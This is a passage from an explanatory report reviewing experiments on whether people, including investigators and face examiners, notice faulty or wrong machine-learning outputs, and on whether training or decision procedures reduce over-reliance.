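The researchers also examined the heat maps without volunteers, using a classifier trained only on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in bamboo. It sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97 per cent accuracy, and the heat maps correctly marked the background as the reason for its answers. The maps were much less useful for detecting other faults. Some kinds of heat map hardly changed when the researchers reset the upper layers of a model to random values, so a plausible map is no evidence that the model is intact. The maps also helped little with wrong labels, because a model trained with the correct label for a photograph and one trained with the wrong label produced very similar maps for that photograph.

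### Knowing what to look for

In 2016, Ribeiro and others used an explanation tool called LIME to show that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But users in later experiments struggled to find faults of this kind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that success depends on whether the user already suspects the particular signal the model relies on.

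They tested this with 200 people. About half had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Only a randomly chosen group knew about the possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Others saw the results of a concept test. In this test, someone names a feature, such as a striped pattern, and supplies pictures containing it. A program then calculates how strongly that feature pushes the model towards a given answer. Another display showed the training photographs that had most influenced the answer. In the control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

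| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People given neither a warning nor an explanation rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. All three explanations lowered the faulty model's rating to 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none was effective, because participants did not reject the model. This is slightly harsh on the heat map and the concept test, since people shown either one rated the faulty model a point below the sound one. The training photographs only made people more cautious about both models.

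A warning alone did not help people notice the faulty model. People who were warned but saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 and the sound model a 3. The median rating fell below 3 only when people knew about the signal and also had a concept test for it.

Tests on hand X-rays help explain why. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every pre-puberty training image, so that a model could learn to estimate age from the tag. To check whether a model had done so, they took images it had put in other age groups, added the tag, and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty group. They called a model spurious if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

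When the tag was in the image, the faulty model's heat maps marked it fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal map, one marking only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. When the planted signal was a blurred background, which is hard to see in a photograph, the similarity was between 0.13 and 0.21, so the blur was hard to find in the heat maps too.

The heat maps could also wrongly suggest that a model was faulty. When the researchers gave tagged X-rays to a model that did not use the tag, its maps still resembled the ideal map for a faulty model, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it.

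Users had even less evidence of a fault when the X-rays were untagged. For three of the four kinds of heat map, the faulty model's maps only weakly resembled the sound model's. But users would have needed a sound version of the same model to see the difference, and investigators never have one.

The researchers themselves did reliably expose the faulty model, by adding the suspected signal and checking whether the answer changed. An investigator who suspects that a photograph's background is affecting the result can do something similar by cropping the photograph and searching again. That suspicion may come from local knowledge, such as an officer knowing that one custody suite photographs everybody against a green wall.

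### Defendants younger than the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran a much larger experiment on dataset shift, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They built one model to predict whether American defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and another to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. One was trained only on people aged at least 25 and the other only on people aged at least 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar cases. A third model guessed people's professions from online biographies and was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

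For each task, the researchers hired 1,296 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some worked alone, while others saw the model's predictions, with colours showing which facts counted for or against each prediction.

The models became less accurate. The pretrial model was correct for 68 per cent of older defendants but only 55 per cent of younger ones. Guessing would have been correct for 50 per cent. The reoffending model's accuracy fell from 66 to 56 per cent, and the profession model's from 84 to 77 per cent.

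In the pretrial task, workers agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at recognising a model's mistakes in unfamiliar cases. But the same drop occurred among workers who never saw the model's predictions, whose "agreement" meant only that they had independently reached the same answer. People's own guesses about young defendants differed more from the model's, which could happen without anyone noticing a fault.

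The other tasks give this reading little more support. In the reoffending task, workers who did not see the model's predictions again agreed with it less often about young defendants, but the drop was not statistically significant in two of the three groups that did see them. In the profession task, overall agreement did not fall for unfamiliar cases.

Workers could hardly have noticed the shift by counting errors. On average, the pretrial model would make about three wrong predictions for ten older defendants and four or five for ten younger ones. A difference that small often arises by chance, so even someone who knew all the right answers could not have used it to detect the shift reliably.

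Some workers could use sliders and menus to change a defendant's age, race, offence or number of arrests and see whether the prediction changed, so they could easily test the effect of a detail that should not matter. These controls did not improve workers' accuracy or reduce their agreement with wrong predictions, compared with fixed displays. In the two court tasks, however, workers with the controls were more likely to call the model's help useful.

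In the pretrial task, they were also more likely to say that age and type of offence had influenced their own decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were more closely linked to the outcome. A pilot study with 15 participants suggests one reason the sliders had so little effect. Some participants barely used them, and one commented, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Such a tool is useful only to someone who has a specific suspicion to test.

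The pilot participants also overruled the model when its explanations seemed counterintuitive. One could not understand why the model rated defendants as more likely to keep to the terms of release if they faced a violent charge. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose. If so, the pattern was real even though it looked spurious. An investigator who rejects every output with an implausible explanation will also reject some good ones.

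### Wrong recommendations

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) examined how often people follow a model when a particular answer is wrong. The 175 volunteers had to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and say which of two photographs showed a larger crowd. They answered some questions alone and others with a recommendation from a real model. The researchers chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong.

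On their own, the volunteers were right about 59 per cent of the animals and 72 per cent of the crowds. A correct recommendation raised both figures to just over 90 per cent. A wrong one reduced them to 22 per cent for animals and 35 per cent for crowds. In the crowd task, a wrong recommendation therefore roughly halved the share of correct answers compared with people working alone.

Over-reliance in this sense can be sensible when a model is usually right and the user has no other evidence, even though it means accepting many of the model's errors. On a normal mix of similar questions, the models were right between 72 and 93 per cent of the time, but the researchers selected questions so that the models were right only half the time. If a model had been right 80 per cent of the time and volunteers had followed it at the same rates, they would have got about 77 per cent of the animals right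 instead of 59 per cent.

Following the model is harder to defend when there are signs that it may be wrong. Half the wrong recommendations came with such signs, either a poor photograph or nearly equal scores for both answers. Volunteers still followed 72 per cent of these in the animal task and 59 per cent in the crowd task, compared with 85 and 70 per cent of wrong recommendations that looked normal. They noticed something, but usually not enough to change their answer. In the animal task, some volunteers could not have noticed the nearly equal scores, because these appeared only in a short video that not everyone watched.

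The four videos explained how the model worked, what data it was trained on, how accurate it was on similar questions, and what scores it had produced in this case. None made people better at resisting wrong recommendations. In the crowd task, volunteers who had to watch them followed the model's recommendations 8 percentage points more often, counting right and wrong ones together, than those who saw only the recommendation. The accuracy figure in the video had no measurable relation to how often people followed the model. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Yin and others found that both stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe for themselves can affect trust.

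Showing people how a model works is not enough either. Adebayo and colleagues describe a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people could see how much weight a simple house-price model gave to each feature of a house, but still found its mistakes hard to detect.

The volunteers in *Misplaced Trust* overruled 29 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones, and about three-quarters of their objections were justified. But that share depends on how often the model is wrong. If they overruled recommendations at the same rates, fewer than half of their objections would be justified with a model that was wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and about one in seven with a model that was wrong in 5 per cent. An investigator who occasionally doubts a very accurate model will usually be wrong to act on that doubt without further evidence.

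The researchers also gave every volunteer a 22-question test of logic, mathematics and machine learning. The 19 people who scored well in both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most other groups, but they still followed many of them. Among people with moderate knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at mathematics and logic did better after watching the videos than those who were not. Among people with similar mathematics scores, those with low and moderate knowledge of machine learning did not differ significantly.

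Suresh and colleagues conclude that skill in mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning for people in this position. The evidence is suggestive at best, because mathematical skill was not randomly assigned, and people who have it may also be more careful or more used to tests. It also does not establish whether teaching these skills would help.

People's descriptions of their own machine-learning knowledge were a poor guide to their scores. More people in the low-scoring group called themselves experts than in either of the better-scoring groups. A manager who chose the most confident officer to check a system's outputs could easily choose someone who knows little about machine learning.

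### Chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. They recruited 308 American adults through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and asked each eight factual questions with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question, half of them incorrectly.

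Answers came alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The last column of the table below averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
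| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so for many of these questions the wrong answer must have sounded more plausible. The table's results therefore apply better to surprising facts than to ordinary ones.

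The explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Even so, people with sources were right only slightly more than half the time. They opened a link for only about 28 per cent of the questions that came with sources alone, and slightly less often when there was also an explanation.

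This test of sources was favourable because the links were all real and relevant, and the pages behind them tended to be accurate. But chatbots have also invented references, as in the case of the football match in Birmingham, and readers who never click on a reference will not discover that it is invented.

Kim and colleagues also found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In its wrong answer about Brazil, for example, Theta gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. None of the twelve explanations for right answers contained a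 contradiction, so an investigator who finds one has good reason to doubt the answer, though most of the wrong explanations contained none either.

People's confidence also didn't indicate whether Theta was right. When they saw an explanation without sources, their confidence in their final answer averaged 5.5 out of 7 if Theta was wrong and 5.3 if it was right.

The researchers generated the explanations with ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, and obtained the wrong ones by asking it why the wrong answer was correct. The experiment therefore did not measure how often a chatbot makes mistakes, and newer models do not make its findings about readers obsolete. Newer models may, however, change how often the warning signs appear, since more coherent writing would presumably contain fewer contradictions.

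The effect of explanations on people has now appeared with several kinds of system, so it is unlikely to depend on one type of model or one way of explaining it. The videos about image classifiers had a similar effect in 2020. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller fact-checking study by Si and others, with 16 people per condition, in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong answers and contradictions reduced it. The evidence that people need to know about a spurious signal in advance is narrower, because it comes from image classifiers.

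### Overfitting and class imbalance

None of these experiments was designed to test whether people notice overfitting or class imbalance. The closest to a test of overfitting used a dog classifier trained on random breed names, which could only have learned peculiarities of its training photographs. People rejected it easily, but such a classifier would get the breed wrong for about nine dogs in ten. An ordinary overfitted model is right much more often, and its mistakes aren't obvious to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

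Most of these designs ruled out class imbalance. Half the recommendations in the animal and crowd tasks were wrong, as were half of Theta's answers, and Liu and colleagues balanced the outcomes in their test cases. Volunteers in these studies therefore never faced the insurance examiner's situation, in which the model works as specified but most of its flags are false.

One question in the knowledge test by Suresh and colleagues, about false positives and false negatives, tested something close to the skill needed in this situation. Fewer than 28 per cent of the volunteers answered it correctly, and it was the only mathematics question among the five hardest. A single multiple-choice question can't show how people would judge a real system, but this result gives little reason to expect that most would do the necessary arithmetic unprompted.

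### Volunteers and investigators

None of these experiments selected participants for investigative work. Crowd workers judging strangers' risk of reoffending have no experience of the courts, and Liu and colleagues note that they are not representative of judges. Experienced investigators may recognise an implausible output that a volunteer would accept, but they may also have more cases, less time and a supervisor who expects them to follow up the flags. It is hard to predict from the volunteers alone whether the experience or the pressures would matter more.

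The stakes were also low. Suresh and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers because they did not want to encourage cheating, and they acknowledge that people may behave differently when decisions have real consequences. Careless participants would make over-reliance look worse than it is. The researchers tried to exclude them, for example by repeating questions or checking attention, but people can pass an attention check without thinking hard about the task. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or more inclined to follow a system so that they can use its output to justify their decision afterwards.

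Faults could be harder to detect at work than in the laboratory, for two reasons. Planted faults are usually stronger than natural ones, because researchers want models that depend heavily on one signal, and a strong fault should be easier to find. Models with planted faults also make far more errors than most investigators would tolerate from a working system, and someone who sees a wrong answer every second time has more chances to become suspicious than someone who sees one a month.

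The experiments are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. Readers can reasonably expect an explanation to make some investigators more willing to accept a wrong flag, but they have no basis for predicting that investigators will accept 83 per cent of wrong flags, because that figure comes from trivia questions.

Investigators have a large advantage over the participants in these experiments because they can look for other evidence. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet, and the workers judging defendants had only seven facts about each person. Participants who doubted an output could do little except replace it with their own guess, whereas a fraud examiner can call the garage or inspect the car. The experiments measure whether people become suspicious from the output alone, so they probably understate what a suspicious investigator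 could find out. They are less reassuring about cases in which nothing prompts the investigator to look.

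## Experiments on training and decision aids

Volunteers often accept a faulty model's outputs, and training might help. Experiments on training need to measure how often people follow right outputs as well as wrong ones, because a course that persuaded investigators to reject every output would eliminate over-reliance but make the model useless.

Training might teach people that models fail in general, or where a particular model fails. Another approach is to change the procedure so that people have to reach their own view before they see the output.

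### Warnings and general lessons

Short warnings did well in early experiments, two of which Puppart and Aru (2025) describe in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text cautioning people that the model would do worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. They then studied literacy lessons for laypeople in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

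Puppart and Aru's own experiment had a different result. They analysed the answers of 36 final-year pupils at Estonian schools. Nineteen, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, its main weaknesses and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. On average, the first group read for about four minutes and the second for about one. Straight afterwards, everyone worked through eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong.

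The trained pupils followed 49 per cent of the wrong answers, against 56 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37 per cent of the right answers, against 19 per cent in the control group, and this difference was statistically significant.

With most models, the lesson would make pupils' decisions worse overall. If ChatGPT had been wrong on one puzzle in ten and the pupils had behaved the same way, the untrained group would have correctly decided whether to follow it 77 per cent of the time, and the trained group only 62 per cent. At these rates, the lesson would improve decisions only with a model that was wrong more than seven times in ten.

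All of these figures are rough because there were so few pupils. The results are compatible with anything from a 27 percentage point fall in over-reliance to a 13 point rise. Puppart and Aru doubt that general distrust explains the results, because distrust should also have made pupils reject more of the wrong answers. It may well have done so, since the trained pupils did reject slightly more wrong answers and the sample was too small to tell.

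Pupils who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT usually still chose another wrong one. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then picked the right one from the remaining four 22 times, when guessing would have given about 17. Similarly, an investigator who rightly doubts a face match still doesn't know who is in the photograph.

A longer lesson that included practice had more promising results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop that explained how chatbots produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a chatbot would answer a given question satisfactorily, asked it the question, judged the reply, and reworded the question if necessary.

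Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in. Half the suggestions were good and half left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils did not know this. The workshop group used 52 per cent of the poor suggestions, and the control group used 67 per cent. They used 74 and 79 per cent of the good suggestions, respectively, which is not a reliable difference.

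The workshop seemed to make pupils doubt selectively, with a larger effect on poor suggestions than on good ones, but the direct test of that difference was inconclusive. Better evidence comes from the pupils' judgements of the chatbot's replies, which were more closely related to the quality of the question in the workshop group than in the control group. Pupils in the workshop group also asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time after using a poor suggestion, compared with 28 per cent in the control group.

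Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomizing pupils, so the classes may have differed from the start. Twenty-seven pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, which is the skill an investigator would need most.

People can still be misled by a model's errors after longer training. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received sound suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors inserted. Those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

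Surveys of what people already know are also hard to interpret, because agreeing with a model is a mistake only when the model is wrong. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and others in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment a model recommended than those who called themselves "extremely familiar". The clinicians who said they were more familiar may have resisted good advice as well as bad.

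### Teaching how the model works

Some courses also explain how the model works internally. For *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a website that lets people without programming skills examine how a large language model processes text through a series of layers. One tool shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer. A second tool copies an internal state from one piece of text into another. The model normally continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If a user copies in the right state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model continues with "Paris" instead, which shows that this state carried information about the city.

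The researchers compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that shows how the parts of a language model fit together. They divided 61 non-experts between the two. A knowledge test afterwards did not establish whether one site taught more or both taught equally well. People using PatchLens found the work less mentally demanding, and 21 of 32 wrote their own text to experiment with, compared with 1 of 29 using Transformer Explainer.

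Investigators would gain little from either site unless what they learned helped them predict errors. A workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held beforehand suggests that this is hard. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used an early form of the first tool, and nine of the ten who finished found signs of interesting behaviour. One of them saw the word "steward" appear in the middle layers after "actor: actress, pilot:", but remained unsure how to draw conclusions about the model's general tendencies.

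Lincroft and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and others on interactive lessons. The lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but people's scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including the one without a lesson.

Simpler models have patterns that people can learn and use. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half came from a travel website, and crowd workers who had never stayed at the hotels invented the other half. The researchers' model added up a weight for each word and classified 86 per cent of new reviews correctly. It treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places.

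In the first of three experiments, 400 people took one of five short tutorials and 80 took none. One tutorial listed rules, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. In others, people judged whether ten example reviews were fake, and after each one saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the ten words that had most influenced that prediction. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without the model's help.

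People who had taken a tutorial were right about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. All five trained groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The most popular tutorial, which combined rules with examples, was not one of those two, although 90 per cent of the people who took it called it useful. Feedback forms therefore cannot replace a test of trainees' accuracy.

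In the second experiment, people took the popular tutorial and then judged reviews in which the telling words were coloured. Their accuracy rose to about 70 per cent. Seeing the model's verdict as well did not raise it significantly further, even with a statement that the model was about 86 per cent accurate. They would have done better by copying every verdict. A third experiment, which also included untrained people, confirmed that a tutorial improved accuracy when the telling words were marked.

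These tutorials taught people to spot fake reviews rather than to judge the model. The model had classified all ten example reviews correctly, so learners never saw it fail. Lai and colleagues report overall accuracy, which does not separate cases where the model was wrong from cases where it was right.

People who learn the patterns a model uses may also learn its mistakes. Before the main experiments, 16 graduate students tried the tutorials while thinking aloud. Seven of the 12 who saw examples memorised words or matched patterns. One reasoned, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" means something else in a review of a New York hotel, where it is probably just a comparison. Someone who has memorised the word without knowing why it was a warning sign will miss this difference and repeat the model's error.

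### Teaching where a model fails

An investigator can't work out which outputs to doubt from a general warning that models make mistakes. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people which outputs to doubt through onboarding, a short course on one particular model taken before using it.

The method needs a set of cases with known answers, and records of how people did on such cases alone and when they chose to rely on the model. A program then looks for groups of similar cases where people's habits lead to the most avoidable errors. For each group, it counts the errors people make now and subtracts the errors they would make by always following the model, or by always ignoring it. It keeps a group if the reduction in errors is large enough and the same advice is right for most of its cases.

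A language model writes a description of each group. The program then looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside it that don't, and prompts the model to improve the description. One resulting description was of driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night.

The course begins with a page of facts about the model. In the main experiment, people had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The page gave the model's accuracy as 78 per cent and that of people working alone as 72 per cent. It also gave the model's accuracy by number of traffic lights: 90 per cent for pictures with more than five, 86 per cent for those with none, and only 62 per cent for those with one to four.

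Each lesson then starts with a single case. The learner answers it with the model's output available, then finds out whether their own answer and the model's were right. After this feedback, the lesson describes the group the case belongs to, gives the advice for that group and shows more examples. Learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Onboarding improved people's accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.2 per cent compared with no onboarding. The model was right more often than people working alone, so distrusting all of its outputs could hardly have produced this gain.

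The same approach had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Showing people the advice beside each question, without the course, made them less accurate. One possible reason is that the kind of question a chatbot gets wrong may be much harder to recognise than a photograph taken at night.

The program also has difficulty finding a model's weak spots. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on simulated models with planted weak spots. On road photographs, the weak spots it found scored 0.02 for agreement with the planted ones, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The traffic-light lessons may therefore have been only roughly right about where the model was weak.

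Letting learners find the weak spots themselves was not reliable either. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposed an earlier version of the course, based on the theory that people decide whether to trust a model by recalling similar cases. In that version, learners wrote their own descriptions of the weak spots. According to Mozannar and colleagues, only half of them got the descriptions right, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards. Some of that difference may reflect the learners' existing ability, since people who are good at spotting patterns would probably do well at both tasks.

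Practice at finding a model's errors did not help in an experiment with 234 people. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) also used fake hotel reviews. People judged ten reviews, went through eight training cases, and judged ten more. In the training, they saw the model's verdict, with the words that had supposedly driven it marked in colour. They corrected any colours that seemed wrong, said whether the verdict was right, and then received feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

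After the training, people's accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent before the training. They also became slightly worse at keeping a right answer when the model was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early may have put people off relying on it.

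That explanation is doubtful because He et al. found no significant difference between the trained and untrained groups in how their reliance changed. Participants may simply have been tired, since the session took about 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30. The safest reading is that the training did not help.

The training's design may explain why. The model was wrong in half the training cases but in only a fifth of the real ones, so the training made it look less reliable than it was. Much of the feedback also concerned the colours of single words, such as "the" and "when". A fraud team that trained only on its model's worst mistakes could likewise learn to doubt it too often. Puppart and Aru recommend that courses also cover the tasks on which a system is reliable.

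### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach changes the order of work rather than what people know. For example, an examiner might have to record a view of a claim before seeing its score. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 paper in which Buçinca and others reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance, which they linked to fast thinking.

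In Puppart and Aru's experiment, pupils who took longer over the wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of the right answers. Pupils who took longer were therefore no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers only observed these times, so some pupils may have taken longer because they already had doubts.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, everyone, including the control group, judged each review before seeing the model's verdict. Once they had committed to an answer, participants switched to the model's in only 31 per cent of disagreements. They also estimated that the model had been right about six times in ten, when it had been right eight times in ten. Because no group saw the verdict first, the experiment can't show the effect of judging first.

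People who performed worse underrated the model most. Without feedback, they could judge it only by whether it agreed with them, and a poor judge of reviews will often disagree with a good model. The pattern is partly circular, though, because people can score well by following a model that is right 80 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an examiner's first judgement is correct on 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they will, on average, agree on 56 and both be wrong in 8 of those, or one in seven. They will disagree on the other 44, and the model will be wrong in 12 of those, or just over one in four. The cases where they disagree are therefore the most worth checking, but an examiner who always kept his own answer in those cases would be wrong in 32 of the 44.

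The benefit depends on the first judgement being independent. This is difficult to arrange with a fraud flag, because a file that reaches the examiner has already been flagged. Besides hiding the score, the insurer would have to mix in some unflagged claims without saying which they were.

### Counts instead of percentages

None of these lessons deals with the problem of rare cases. In the earlier insurance example, 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 90 per cent of frauds and 5 per cent of honest claims. Many people who saw only those percentages would conclude that a flagged claim is probably fraudulent.

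The same facts are much easier to use when stated as counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. Of every 1,000 claims, 10 are fraudulent. The model flags 9 of those and about 50 of the 990 honest claims, so only 9 of about 59 flags are right.

The counts help because they already include the base rate. With percentages, the examiner has to remember that 5 per cent of a very large group can outnumber 90 per cent of a small one. In experiments that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published in 1995, people solved problems of this kind considerably more often when they received counts. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported in 2001 that people could learn in under two hours to convert percentages into counts, and that they retained the skill better over the following weeks than people trained in the formula.

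Counts help examiners calculate how often flags are right, but that calculation is only part of the decision. An examiner who knows that 9 in 59 flags are right may still treat the file in front of them as one of the nine. Counts also can't correct a bad estimate of the base rate or show which flags are wrong.

### Choosing what to teach

Teaching people a particular model's weak spots has the best support of the three approaches, because it improved people's decisions in the traffic-light experiment without making them distrust a good model. But another experiment with this approach failed, and the successful one used a task in which people could see the relevant features themselves. Evidence also supports having people make their own judgment before they see the model's output, which can reduce over-reliance but may also make them stick to their own mistakes. The evidence for general warnings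 is mixed, and the experiment with Estonian pupils shows that a warning can do harm.

Training seems more likely to make people distrust everything when it lists a model's failures without saying how common they are or how to recognise them. The French workshop gave pupils something to do when they had doubts, such as rewording the question, while the Estonian text mostly gave information. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that practice made the difference.

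A police force could use the best-supported approach only if someone had already tested the model on local cases with known answers, since the lessons come from those cases. Dataset shift or a change to the model would also make the lessons outdated. If a supplier fixed a face-recognition system that did badly on night-time photographs, officers who had learned to doubt its matches on such photographs would keep rejecting good ones until someone retrained them.

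It is also unclear how long any change in behaviour lasts. Puppart and Aru, Lai and colleagues, and He and colleagues all tested their participants within the same session, while Clerc and colleagues waited two days. A detective may not see a convincing but wrong match until a year after the course, and by then may have seen dozens of correct ones.

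## Experiments with professional face and fingerprint examiners

Some people's job is to check possible matches that software has found. When British police search for a suspect's face in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, software lists the most similar images. An operator verifies any match and passes it to the investigating officers. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports 252,798 retrospective searches in England and Wales in 2024.

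Researchers distinguish facial reviewers, who make many quick face comparisons, from facial examiners, who spend much longer on each one and may give evidence in court. Fingerprint examiners do similar work with marks from crime scenes. All three groups specialize in faces or fingerprints rather than machine-learning models, and most detectives don't specialize in either.

### Eight faces from a million passports

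In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff of the Australian Passport Office on a version of their daily work. For each passport photograph, commercial software searched more than a million others and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the person being searched for, then shuffled the faces. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or say that it was absent.

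The 24 reviewers gave the right answer for 48.1 per cent of the lists, and 48 untrained people did so for 47.6 per cent. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50 per cent without finding any matches. Seven examiners did much better, at 69.1 per cent. They picked fewer wrong faces than the other groups but were just as likely to say that a face was absent when it was there.

The reviewers had worked for the office for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better. Individual passport staff scored between 20 and 85 per cent. Each person judged 180 lists, so luck would typically move a score by only about 4 percentage points, and most of this spread must reflect real differences between people.

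It is unclear why the examiners did better. There were only seven, and they were not randomly assigned to the job. They may have had more natural talent, or learned from colleagues and from feedback on their decisions.

White and colleagues suggest halving a system's benchmark accuracy to allow for its users' errors. This is too simple, because half the test lists contained a match. In passport screening, nearly all lists would contain only strangers, since a match under another name is a sign of fraud, and one estimate put fraud at 1 in 400 applications. Rare targets are also easier to miss. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when the fakes were rare.

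### Why better software can make the check harder

In an older experiment by Bruce and others, people looked for a face among ten photographs and were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The passport task was harder partly because the two photographs of each person were taken years apart. But people also did badly on lists without a match, where ageing could not explain their mistakes. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds closer lookalikes than researchers do when they choose by hand from a small collection.

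Another of their results fits this explanation. Participants judged 52 per cent of the non-Caucasian faces correctly and 48 per cent of the Caucasian ones, although people usually do worse with faces of an ethnicity other than their own. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more candidates when it searched for strangers resembling a Caucasian applicant. The difference was small, though, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

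A better algorithm should have a similar effect to a larger database, because it replaces candidates whom anyone could rule out at a glance with people who look more like the person sought. If the list always has eight places, at least seven still go to the wrong people. If the person sought is not in the database, all eight candidates are wrong, and the better algorithm makes them more convincing to the operator.

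The whole system can still improve if the software shows only candidates above a threshold. Suppose an old algorithm produces 100 false candidates and the operator rejects 95 of them. A new one produces only 20, but they are closer look-alikes and the operator rejects 16. False matches that reach detectives fall from five to four, while the share of errors the operator catches falls from 95 to 80 per cent. A police force that still counted on the operator to catch 95 per cent would overestimate this safeguard.

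This argument is an inference, because White and colleagues tested one program rather than comparing lists from weaker and stronger algorithms. It would fail if quite different things misled people and algorithms. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, suspect that similar facial features mislead both, which would make some of the software's errors hard for people to see.

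### The order of a fingerprint list

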